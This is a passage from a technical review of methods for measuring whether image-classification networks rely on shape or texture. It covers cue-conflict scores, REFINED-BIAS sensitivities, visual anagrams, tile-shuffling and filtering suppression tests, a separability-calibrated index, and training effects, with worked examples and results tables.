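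$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

An image contributes 1 if the correct class comes first, 0.5 if it comes second and 0.01 if it comes hundredth. Plain accuracy would count the last two equally, as zero. The preference for shape is then

$$\text{shape preference}=\frac{\text{shape sensitivity}}{\text{shape sensitivity}+\text{texture sensitivity}}$$

and texture preference is 1 minus this. Take an invented network tested on four images of each kind:

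- On the shape images, the correct class has ranks 1, 2, 1 and 10. The shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.65.
- On the texture images, the ranks are 1, 4, 2 and 100. The texture sensitivity is (1 + 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.44.
- The shape preference is 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.44) = 0.60.

If every rank were ten times as large, the sensitivities would fall to 0.065 and 0.044, but the preference would still be 0.60. Reported alone, the new preference score therefore has the same fault as the old ratio, and the improvement comes from reporting the two sensitivities.

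The table shows six ResNet-50 networks that differ only in their training. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* reports the sensitivities and the cue-conflict scores (with 16 categories), and the shape preferences follow from the sensitivities.

| Training | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference | Shape bias, cue-conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50% | 22% |
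| Photographs and stylised images | 0.73 | 0.51 | 59% | 37% |
| AugMix | 0.73 | 0.53 | 58% | 32% |
| A1, a recipe that mixes pairs of images | 0.83 | 0.67 | 55% | 21% |
| MoCo v3, contrastive learning | 0.61 | 0.44 | 58% | 31% |
| Strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 46% | 74% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 has no clear preference between shape and texture. The paper's text gives its texture preference as 0.49, against 0.77 on the cue-conflict images, but the published sensitivities give 0.50. Mixing pairs of images improved sensitivity to both shape and texture, but the cue-conflict score doesn't reflect this. Contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same picture, raised the shape preference mostly by making the network worse at texture.

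Adversarial training more than tripled the cue-conflict score but lowered sensitivity to both shape and texture. A network can therefore have a high shape bias yet recognise pure shapes less well than an ordinary ResNet-50.

The two tests also differ on whether a preference for shape goes with higher accuracy on ImageNet. On the cue-conflict images, the more accurate networks lean towards texture among ResNet-50s with different training, but towards shape among different architectures with the same training. On the REFINED-BIAS images, the more accurate networks lean towards shape in both comparisons. This removes a contradiction between earlier studies, but agreement between the two comparisons doesn't prove that the correlation is correct.

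### How far to trust the new test

To validate REFINED-BIAS, Kim and colleagues predicted how each training method should affect a ResNet-50 and checked whether the scores agreed. They expected training on stylised and similar images, contrastive learning, texture distortion and image mixing to strengthen shape preference. They expected no change from adversarial training, because it teaches a network to resist changes too small for people to notice. REFINED-BIAS matched all five predictions, while the cue-conflict score clearly matched only the one for texture distortion. Compared with the ordinary ResNet-50, the cue-conflict score gave networks trained on mixed images slightly less shape bias and adversarially trained networks much more.

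The argument depends on the predictions being correct. Several earlier studies found that adversarially trained networks favour shape. If those studies are right, the prediction of no change is wrong, and the result that Kim and colleagues count as a success is an error. The groups for contrastive learning and for stylised and similar images also contain only three networks each.

The validation also depends on the choice of classes. When Kim and colleagues repeated it with classes that have neither a distinctive shape nor a distinctive texture, none of the four predicted increases was statistically significant, and adversarial training did have a significant effect. They take this as a reason to use distinctive classes, which is sensible if the aim is a clear signal. But most ImageNet classes are less distinctive, so results from distinctive ones may not describe how a network handles the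 rest.

BagNets provide better evidence that the images separate shape from texture. A BagNet limited to 9-pixel squares can't piece together an outline, so its shape sensitivity should be low. It was 0.05, and its texture sensitivity was 0.72. With 33-pixel squares, shape sensitivity was 0.24 and texture sensitivity was 0.80.

A larger problem is that no REFINED-BIAS image contains a conflict between shape and texture. The shape images show clocks and hourglasses, and the texture images show strawberries and coral. A network that recognised both kinds equally well would have a shape preference of 50%, but it might still answer "strawberry" every time someone put strawberry texture on an hourglass. Kim and colleagues argue that comparing the cues in pure form measures preference more precisely. The comparison does remove failures to recognise a competing cue, but it measures the difference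 between two sensitivities on different classes, whereas the word "preference" suggests that the network chose between cues.

The shape images are also unlike photographs, which was the reason Geirhos and colleagues gave for making cue-conflict images. CNNs can often classify white lines on black, with an accuracy of 46%, but some networks may do better because of their training and not because they use shape more. The A1 recipe, for instance, includes changes that partly invert the colours of training images, which might account for some of its high shape sensitivity.

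### Tests of the global arrangement

A network that ignores texture might still rely on local contours, recognising an owl from one eye without using the arrangement of its parts. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, tested whether networks use that arrangement, with 2,400 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they generated two images with the same local patterns in a scrambled layout, using the texture half of the style-transfer method without the half that preserves layout. They then showed a network all three images and compared its final internal vectors. The image whose vector differs most from the other two counts as the network's answer, which is correct if that image is the original photograph. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

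| Network or people | Shape bias, cue-conflict | Correct answers, scrambled layout |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.4% | 69.4% |
| ViT-S | 37.7% | 70.9% |
| ViT-B | 43.1% | 54.8% |
| ViT-L | 53.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-B, trained with DINO | – | 74.9% |
| ViT-B, masked autoencoder | – | 93.7% |
| People | – | 85.5% |

ViT-B has twice ResNet-50's shape bias but detects a scrambled layout less often. A ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images outperformed every other network in the study on the cue-conflict images, yet it scored 52.6% on the scrambled-layout test, well below the ordinary ResNet-50. Maps of the pixels that most affected the output suggest a reason. For pictures of an owl, a network trained with stylised images relied mainly on small details, such as an eye, that survive a change of style.

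This supports the claim that resisting style transfer is a poor proxy for using global shape. But training on stylised images doesn't always lower the score. When Wen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on photographs plus some stylised images, it scored 73.3%, slightly above the ordinary network.

The test may also reward a model for noticing traces of the scrambling algorithm, not just for sensitivity to shape. The two scrambled images come from the same algorithm and may share traces that the photograph lacks. A masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, so it may be unusually good at noticing these traces, which would help explain how it outperformed people.

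Visual anagrams avoid this problem because both images in a pair contain the same pieces. Doshi and colleagues used a text-to-image model to paint pictures made of 16 square tiles, which show, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. At each step of generation, the model removes noise from both arrangements, and the method combines the two corrections, so the tiles come to suit both animals. The set has 72 pairs drawn from nine animal categories. The configural shape score (CSS) of a classifier $f$ is the share of pairs for which it names both animals correctly:

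$$\text{CSS}(f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i^{(1)})=y_i^{(1)}\ \text{and}\ f(x_i^{(2)})=y_i^{(2)}\right]$$

Here $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ are the two images in pair $i$, and $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$ are their labels. A classifier that used only the tiles would give the same answer for both arrangements, so it could get at most one right and would score zero. Random guessing would score 1/81, or 1.2%.

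Rearranging the tiles also creates new edges where they meet, and a network might use these edges instead of the whole layout. This is unlikely, because BagNets, which can detect the edges but not the layout, scored only 1.4% to 5.5%, or one to four pairs out of 72.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | CSS |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
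| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 75.0% | 77.8% |

The two B/16 networks have nearly the same accuracy on photographs, but their scores on the anagrams differ by 54 points. With only 72 pairs, the standard error is about five points, so small differences mean little. Training on stylised images, adversarial training, and silencing all but the most active units each raised shape bias without changing CSS much. Across the 86 networks, the correlation between shape bias (corrected for accuracy) and CSS was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

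Doshi and colleagues also restricted which patches could exchange information in one of DINOv2's middle layers. The CSS fell sharply when each patch could use only neighbours one or two patches away, but hardly changed when it could use only more distant ones. This is direct evidence that DINOv2 uses relations between distant parts of the picture to solve the anagrams.

The objection to icons is weaker here. Doshi and colleagues also had people answer by clicking on icons, but each anagram has a single correct answer, so the icons can't bias a choice between shape and texture.

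A confound from the tests of style also applies here. The anagrams are paintings, generated from prompts that asked for simple black paint on a grey background, so part of SigLIP's lead may come from familiarity with paintings in its web data. Testing with photographic anagrams, or with a SigLIP model trained only on photographs, would help to separate this familiarity from sensitivity to layout.

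## Measuring reliance by removing shape or texture

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, both the fur and the outline indicate a cat, but a network may depend on one far more than the other. Feature reliance is the accuracy a network loses when shape or texture is removed from ordinary images. It can differ completely from the preference that cue-conflict images measure.

Take an invented classifier that adds up points for each class and picks the class with the most:

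- The object's shape gives the correct class 2 points in every photograph.
- The object's texture gives it 3 points in 40 photographs out of 100. In the other 60 the object is too distant or blurred, and texture gives nothing.
- The strongest wrong class always has 1 point.

This classifier gets all 100 photographs right. With texture removed, it still gets all 100 right, because the 2 points for shape beat 1. With shape removed, it gets only the 40 with a visible texture right. In cue-conflict images, style transfer spreads a clear texture over the whole picture, so texture always beats shape by 3 points to 2 and the shape bias is 0%. The classifier therefore always classifies by texture when the cues conflict, but on ordinary photographs only removing shape lowers its accuracy.

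### The procedure of Burgert and colleagues

Suppression tests measure feature reliance without hybrid pictures, so they also work where it makes no sense to put the texture of one class on the shape of another. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the work, says in *Rethinking how models "see"* that the project began because the cue-conflict test could not compare networks trained on everyday photographs with networks trained on satellite images.

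Burgert and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They chose 50 ImageNet validation images for each of 16 categories, 800 in total. They took the images that a pretrained ResNet-50 classified most confidently, and added some by hand for airplane, knife and oven, which had too few.
2. To suppress global shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles, each about 75 pixels wide. To suppress local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose tiles are about 37 pixels wide.
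3. To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter. To suppress colour, they converted the image to greyscale.
4. They checked with four image metrics that the alterations weakened the intended cue and spared the others.
5. They showed the images to 20 people, who saw each image once, in one of its five versions, for 200 milliseconds.
6. They ran the networks on the same images and divided the accuracy on each altered version by the accuracy on the clean one.

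A bilateral filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and gives less weight to neighbours with a different colour. For a pixel $p$ with colour $I(p)$ and neighbours $q$, the new value is

$$\hat{I}(p)=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{q} I(q)\,e^{-\|p-q\|^2/2\sigma_s^2}\,e^{-\|I(p)-I(q)\|^2/2\sigma_c^2}$$

where $W$ is the sum of the weights. The neighbourhood was 12 pixels wide, with $\sigma_s=75$ and $\sigma_c=170$. Distance hardly matters at these settings, but colour does. A neighbour whose colour differs by 20 gets 99% of the full weight, and one that differs by 170 gets 61%. The filter therefore smooths fur and grass thoroughly and strong edges less so.

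Two of the metrics track texture. Local variance is the average contrast inside small windows, and high-frequency energy is the share of the image's signal in fine detail. The other two track shape. Edge similarity compares the edge maps of the two images, and gradient correlation compares how brightness changes from pixel to pixel. A value of 1 means no change from the original.

| Alteration | Local variance | High-frequency energy | Edge similarity | Gradient correlation |
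|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.548 | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.855 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.392 | 0.306 | 0.744 | 0.579 |
| Shuffled tiles, 6 × 6 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.205 | 0.147 |

Burgert and colleagues preferred the bilateral filter to Gaussian blur because it preserves more of the edges. The perfect texture scores for shuffling don't show that it leaves texture unchanged. Shuffling creates sharp borders between tiles, which add fine detail, but the formulas cap both scores at 1 and so hide any increase.

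### What people and networks lost

The table gives accuracy on the clean images, then the share of it that remains after each alteration.

| | Clean accuracy | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 95.4% | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 93.1% | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
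| ConvNeXtV2, a recent CNN | 94.0% | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 85.6% | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT | 92.9% | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT | 93.6% | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 loses about as much from removing texture as from the coarse shuffle, and far more from the fine shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. They attribute this reliance more to training than to the CNN design, since the same architecture keeps 62% with longer training and stronger augmentation. Modern training does not fully explain the difference, because EfficientNet also had it and keeps only 24%.

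These numbers depend partly on the choice of images. A ResNet-50 can lose some of the evidence in a photograph it classifies with great confidence and still be right. When Burgert and colleagues repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average share kept under texture suppression was 62% instead of 80%, and the share kept under local shape suppression was 24%. Part of the extra loss must come from the finer classes, since telling two retrievers apart takes more detail than recognising a dog. The cues still ranked in the same order, and 88% of the classes lost more from the fine shuffle than from the filter. The exceptions include corn, guacamole, stone walls and zebras, which lost unusually little when the tiles moved. This makes sense because people also recognise them largely by their surface.

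Tile borders also do damage of their own. As a control, Burgert and colleagues copied only the two-pixel-wide borders from a shuffled image onto the original, leaving every tile in place. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 54% with the borders alone and 7% with the full shuffle. The ResNet-50 with the modern recipe kept 55% and 34%, so most of its loss already appeared without any shuffling. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91% and 35%. Burgert and colleagues are right that borders can't explain the whole effect, but the size of the artefact varies so much between networks that it distorts comparisons among them. (They ran the control with 2, 4 and 8 tiles per side, and not with the 6 of the main experiment.)

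Some networks may have encountered such borders in training. The modern recipe includes CutMix, whose pasted pieces have similar edges, and random erasing, which blanks out a rectangle. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of overlap can affect results for pretrained networks. It may explain part of the rise from 28% to 62%.

The scoring rule matters less. Burgert and colleagues added up a network's probabilities for all ImageNet classes in a category and counted an answer as correct only if the sum exceeded 0.5. Taking the category with the highest sum instead raises the standard ResNet-50's score from 28% to 36% under local shape suppression and from 80% to 84% under texture suppression, so the score is still lower under local shape suppression.

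As with sketches and silhouettes, accuracy may drop because the altered images are unfamiliar rather than because they contain less information. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant colour. A ResNet-50 trained on normal photographs then classified 0.5% of the ImageNet images correctly. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the damaged images reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% for one trained and tested on intact images. Much of the information needed for classification was still there, but the first network could use almost none of it. The shuffled and filtered photographs in the suppression test are less strange, but none of the networks had trained on photographs altered in exactly that way.

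### Local and global shape

The distinction between local and global shape comes from Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They altered six black silhouettes that VGG-19 could classify (a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin) in two ways. First, they rearranged the parts of each silhouette, which destroyed its overall shape but kept most of the contour segments. Separately, they gave the original outline saw teeth, destroying the local contours while keeping the overall shape. VGG-19's answer counted as correct if the right class was among its top five. Ten people saw each kind of silhouette for one second and wrote down what it was.

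| | Rearranged parts | Saw-toothed outline |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| People | 23% | 92% |

The test used only six pictures, and the saw teeth may have acted as a misleading texture, since VGG-19 often labeled the pictures as curly-haired dogs. Still, the difference from people is very large. A follow-up, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, summarizes the earlier work as showing that CNNs clearly use local contour features but seem to have no access to global shape.

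"No access" is probably too strong for ResNet-50, which loses 17% of its accuracy when nine large tiles change places. Doshi and colleagues used visual anagrams to measure this more directly. They compared how similar a network's vectors were for two kinds of image pair: a wolf and an elephant made of the same tiles, and two wolves made of different tiles. In ResNet-50, the pair with the same tiles was more similar at every layer, so the tiles affected the vectors more than the animal did. In EVA-CLIP, a large web-trained ViT, that pair was also more similar in the early layers, but the two wolves were more similar in the later ones.

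Shuffling tiles does not cleanly separate local shape from texture. A BagNet that uses only 33-pixel squares classifies 61% of ImageNet images correctly, according to Doshi and colleagues. In a 6 × 6 shuffle with 37-pixel tiles, only about 2% of the possible 33-pixel squares lie entirely inside one tile, and the shuffle breaks up the rest. Even a network that sees nothing larger than an eye or a patch of stripes would therefore lose much of its accuracy. The standard ResNet-50's drop in accuracy under this shuffle could come from losing small parts of objects or coarse texture.

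Researchers also disagree about what a drop in accuracy under shuffling means. Burgert and colleagues see the standard ResNet-50's steep drop as a weakness that people mostly don't share. *The Shape of Events* (2026) treats such a drop as evidence that its own edge-oriented network uses shapes that extend across tiles, because a network that used only the texture inside each tile would lose little accuracy. Both interpretations are possible, and accuracy alone can't show which is correct. The same paper found that a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet had curves comparable to the ordinary baseline's under both shuffled and rotated tiles, so raising the shape bias did not make the network more sensitive to the arrangement of the tiles.

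### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each of five medical datasets and five satellite datasets. The number of classes differs from one to the next, so they corrected the relative accuracy for guessing:

$$\text{relative accuracy}=\frac{A_{\text{sup}}-A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{orig}}-A_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{sup}}$ is the accuracy with a cue suppressed, $A_{\text{orig}}$ the accuracy on the original images and $A_{\text{chance}}$ the accuracy of random guessing. If accuracy on five classes falls from 60% to 40%, the plain ratio is 67%. Random guessing would get 20%, so the corrected value is (40 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 50%.

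On everyday photographs, shuffling tiles reduced accuracy the most, and removing texture or colour had little effect. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, which carries diagnostic information in pictures of skin or stained tissue. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which are already grey. Removing texture from medical images reduced accuracy moderately for tissue and blood cells, and hardly at all for retinas and skin. On satellite images, removing texture lowered accuracy substantially in all five sets, and removing colour also had a clear effect. This is expected, since fields and residential areas have no typical outline.

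The retina results are weaker evidence than some of the other medical results because the network classified only 57.5% of the clean images correctly, which leaves little accuracy to lose. On satellite images, pretraining on ImageNet increased the accuracy lost to shape suppression by up to 7% and reduced the accuracy lost to texture or colour suppression by up to 20%. Feature reliance therefore depends on training history as well as on the images.

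The satellite result raises doubt about whether reliance on different cues can be compared at all. A filter 12 pixels wide smooths the fur of a cat that fills the picture, but it might blur a whole house in an aerial photograph. The network may lose more accuracy on aerial photographs because the filter removes more of what identifies the class.

### The reply: matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object to the main result on the grounds that a larger loss under shuffling doesn't show that the network relies more on shape if shuffling destroys more information about the class than filtering does. The four image metrics can't show which operation destroys more of this information, because they measure changes in pixels. When Jiang and colleagues moved an image five pixels sideways,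 the two shape metrics fell sharply, although the image's class was still obvious.

In the tests by Burgert and colleagues, people kept 98% of their accuracy after the filter and 76% after the fine shuffle, so the shuffle probably does remove more than the filter. Allowing for this does not reverse the finding, since dividing the standard ResNet-50's figures by the human ones gives 81% for texture and 36% for local shape. This correction is rough, because people rely on shape too.

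Jiang and colleagues use a measure that involves neither people nor the networks under test. Their Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) estimates how much harder an alteration makes it to tell the categories apart. They compute it on an 800-image set built by the same protocol:

1. Shrink each clean image to 128 × 128 pixels. Describe it with wavelet features, which record how strongly patterns of different sizes and directions occur in different parts of the image.
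2. Standardise the features and reduce them to at most 512 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most.
3. Apply linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate the 16 categories. At most 15 remain.
4. Put the altered images through exactly the same steps, without fitting anything again.
5. Measure how well separated the categories are, for the clean images and for each alteration.

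Let $\mathbf{z}_i$ be the position of image $i$ in the final space, $y_i$ its category, $n_k$ the number of images in category $k$, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_k$ the average position of category $k$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ the average of all images. The scatter between categories and the scatter within them are

$$S_B=\sum_{k} n_k\|\boldsymbol{\mu}_k-\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2,\qquad S_W=\sum_{k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\|\mathbf{z}_i-\boldsymbol{\mu}_k\|^2$$

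and the separability is $J=S_B/S_W$, with a tiny constant added to $S_W$ to prevent division by zero. The index for an alteration $c$ is

$$\text{SDI}_c=1-\frac{J_c}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

For example, in one dimension, two clean cat images might lie at 0 and 2, and two clean dog images at 8 and 10. The category averages are 1 and 9 and the overall average is 5, so $S_B = 2\times16+2\times16=64$, $S_W=4$ and $J=64/4=16$. If blurring moves the cats to 2 and 4 and the dogs to 6 and 8, $S_B$ falls to 16, $S_W$ stays at 4 and $J$ falls to 4. The SDI is then 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. An SDI of 0 means that the categories are as easy to separate as before.

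Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which moves the points of a grid and stretches the image smoothly between them, so that no tile borders appear. They applied each operator at many strengths, measured the SDI and the share of accuracy each network kept at each setting, and compared the two operators over the range of SDI values that both reached. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these CNNs rely more on texture than on shape under the operators they tested.

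ViTs kept more accuracy than CNNs over most of the range of blur and at high levels of distortion. Jiang and colleagues also used network features to predict the brain responses of eight people looking at photographs. When the networks received blurred or distorted versions, the predictions worsened less for ViTs than for CNNs.

### How much of the reversal comes from the operators

Jiang and colleagues matched the damage and also replaced both operators. Their pilot results, measured at one typical strength per operator before any matching, help separate the effects of these two changes. The table gives the share of clean accuracy each CNN kept.

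| Network | Gaussian blur | Grid distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 72.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4% | 74.5% |
| EfficientNet | 75.5% | 72.7% |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0% | 72.1% |

Before matching by SDI, four of the five CNNs already lost more from blur than from distortion. Matching changed the order only for EfficientNet, so most of the reversal comes from the new operators and the strengths chosen for them.

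In the earlier study, ResNet-50 kept 80% under the texture operator and 28% under the fine shuffle, which is 52 points more with texture suppressed. In the pilot, it keeps 64% under blur and 72% under distortion, which is 8 points less with texture suppressed. About three-quarters of this 60-point swing comes from the shape operator. The comparison is approximate because the two groups may have used different ResNet-50 networks and selected different images.

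ResNet-50 keeps 72% after grid distortion, which the image metrics would not have predicted. Distortion scored 0.223 for edge similarity and 0.015 for gradient correlation, so by these measures it disturbs shape at least as much as the 6 × 6 shuffle. A warped cat still has whole eyes and ears, only slightly out of place, and the shape metrics respond to the displacement. This supports the criticism that such metrics don't measure how recognizable the category remains. Distortion also leaves most local contours intact, so it is more like the coarse shuffle, under which the standard ResNet-50 kept 83%, than the fine one.

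Blur weakens contours as well as removing texture. Burgert and colleagues found that it cut gradient correlation to 0.579, against 0.855 for the bilateral filter. Some of what Jiang and colleagues count as reliance on texture may therefore be reliance on small contours, which Burgert and colleagues would call local shape. The two studies probably agree more than their conclusions do. In both, an ordinary ResNet-50 depends heavily on small-scale detail and less on the overall layout, but the groups name that detail differently.

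The SDI may also overstate the harm done by distortion. The wavelet features depend on where in the image a pattern occurs, so distortion could raise the index just by moving patterns. A distortion and a blur with the same SDI would then not be equally harmful, and the CNNs would look more dependent on texture than they are. Computing the SDI for the five-pixel shift would test this, since a good index should stay near zero. Jiang and colleagues also measured the clean separability on the same 800 images that they used to fit the space. With up to 512 dimensions for 800 images, the fit will exaggerate how well separated the clean categories are, and almost any alteration will then look damaging. They report broadly similar trends with three other measures of separability, but that does not help if all of them use the same features.

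### What to vary and what to report

Testers should compare each texture-removing operator (bilateral filter and Gaussian blur) with each shape-removing operator (shuffled tiles and grid distortion). A claim that a network relies more on one cue should hold in most of the four comparisons. Each operator needs a range of strengths, plotted as a curve, because the strength chosen can change which cue appears to matter more. These tests are quick to run. Burgert and colleagues needed one to ten minutes to evaluate a network on one dataset.

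The estimate of damage should come from images outside the test set. Human accuracy on the same altered images is a useful second estimate, and showing how the conclusion differs between the two is better than choosing one. Operators that leave visible traces need a control like the copied tile borders, run at the main test's grid size on every network compared.

The photographs should be a random sample, or a sample filtered by people or by several different networks, so that the comparison doesn't favor a network whose confidence was used to choose them. The report should include the accuracy on unaltered images, the accuracy under each alteration, and the ratio of the two, along with how the answers were scored and whether the ratio is corrected for guessing. It should also list any training augmentations that resemble the alterations, such as blurring or pasted rectangles.

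Redundant cues need a separate test. The invented classifier can classify 40 photographs from either shape or texture alone, so removing one cue at a time makes both look unnecessary for those photographs. Burgert and colleagues therefore also suppressed cues in pairs, on everyday photographs. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower with only texture, and almost zero with only colour.

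Retraining shows how much usable information an alteration leaves, but it takes a lot of computing time. Burgert and colleagues needed about ten days on a single graphics processor to train one ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Retraining also produces a new network, which may behave differently from the original. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how the retrained network can learn the class from the pattern of deleted pixels. An alteration applied in the same way to every image, such as a fixed blur or a random shuffle, should avoid this problem.

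## What makes a model favour texture or shape

A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs has a shape bias of about 22%, and the same architecture trained on stylised ones reaches 81%. Some researchers conclude that the training pictures cause the preference for texture, while others think that convolution itself favours texture and that different pictures only mask this preference. Further experiments have changed the training objective, the order of training and, for models that take text, the wording of the question. A network's shape bias can rise simply because it gets worse at recognising texture, so each explanation also needs support from a second kind of test.

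### Training pictures without useful texture

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that training on ImageNet makes networks favour texture. BagNets can classify many ImageNet photographs from small square patches, so a network has little need to learn whole shapes. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on Stylized-ImageNet, where texture no longer indicates the class, its shape bias was 81%, higher than with ImageNet training.

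The training images were made with one style-transfer algorithm and the cue-conflict images with another, so that the result would not depend on a single method. But both algorithms spread a foreign texture over the whole picture, so the network was trained extensively to ignore roughly what the test adds.

The table shows how four versions of ResNet-50 performed on photographs. The last column gives mean average precision on Pascal VOC 2007, a score out of 100 for finding the objects in a picture and drawing boxes around them.

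| Training images | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Object detection |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.1% | 70.7 |
| Stylised images | 60.2% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 |
| Both, then photographs again | 76.7% | 75.1 |

Geirhos and colleagues credit the detection gains to a shape-based representation, since bounding boxes follow the outlines of objects. But the network trained only on stylised images has a shape bias of 81% and detects objects no better than one trained on ordinary images. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* reports a shape bias of only 37% for a ResNet-50 trained on both stylised and ordinary images. The larger and more varied training set may explain the better detection just as well.

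On other shape tests, stylised training made a ResNet-50 more sensitive to pure shape images, but it helped little with visual anagrams and gave no clear gain on scrambled layouts. It therefore seems to help a network use contours, but there is little sign that it helps the network use the arrangement of an object's parts.

### Cropping, colour and noise

Style transfer may not be necessary to make a model favour shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, examined the ordinary alterations made to training photographs. The standard method cuts out a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the picture and enlarges it to full size. A small crop of a cat may contain plenty of fur but only a piece of the outline, so fur is a more dependable cue than shape during training.

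Training on crops from the centre of each picture, instead of random crops, raised the shape bias of all four CNNs tested, for example from 19.5% to 28.4% for ResNet-50 and from 28.2% to 37.5% for AlexNet. It also lowered accuracy on photographs by 3 to 9 points, probably because the training pictures were less varied.

They also tried other alterations on ResNet-50, applying each to a random half of the training images. Gaussian noise alone raised the shape bias to 30.7%, distorted colours to 25.8% and blur to 25.2%. Rotating pictures by quarter turns had no effect (19.4%). In the next table, the alterations are cumulative, so each row includes all the changes above it. "Shape answers" and "texture answers" are shares of all cue-conflict images.

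| Training | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% | 9.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% | 11.1% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% | 12.6% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
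| + alterations on 75% of images | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% | 15.1% |
| + three times as many epochs | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% | 14.9% |

Shape answers more than tripled while the combined share of shape and texture answers stayed near 60%, so the rise in shape bias was not just a loss of texture recognition. Besides changing the cue-conflict score, the intervention raised accuracy on sketches and stylised images.

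But sketch accuracy and shape bias don't rise in proportion. Colour distortion accounts for 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained on sketches but only 6.3 of the 42.7 points gained in shape bias. From the fifth row to the last, shape bias rises by another 13.5 points but sketch accuracy doesn't improve. Much of the gain on sketches may simply come from the network learning not to depend on colour, which most sketches lack.

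The suppression test by Burgert and colleagues also suggests that training affects which features a model relies on. A modern training recipe more than doubled the share of accuracy that a ResNet-50 kept after the fine shuffle, though part of that gain may come from augmentations that resemble the test.

### The training objective

ImageNet's labels might also push networks towards texture, because telling 120 dog breeds apart requires attention to fur. To test this, Hermann and colleagues trained networks on tasks that need no labels, then froze the convolutional layers and trained a new classifier on top with the ImageNet labels.

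| Objective (ResNet-50) | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 21.9% | 13.5% | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| Predicting how far a picture has been turned | 32.3% | 14.2% | 29.8% | 44.4% |
| Matching altered copies (Exemplar) | 14.4% | 7.5% | 44.7% | 41.8% |
| Matching altered copies (SimCLR) | 37.0% | 17.3% | 29.4% | 69.2% |
| Labels, with SimCLR's alterations | 40.4% | 23.1% | 34.0% | 76.3% |

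The network trained to predict rotations has a higher shape bias than the ordinary one, but nearly all of the rise comes from worse texture recognition, and the number of shape answers is almost the same. SimCLR, a contrastive method, raised both the shape bias and the number of shape answers. However, training with labels on images altered as in SimCLR gave a higher shape bias than SimCLR itself, so most of SimCLR's advantage probably comes from the alterations.

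None of the label-free networks passed 50%, so the labels can't be the whole cause of texture bias. They may still contribute, because the final classifier learned from ImageNet's labels. The evidence on training objectives also comes only from cue-conflict images, whereas sketch results also support the work on augmentation.

### Shape information that the output ignores

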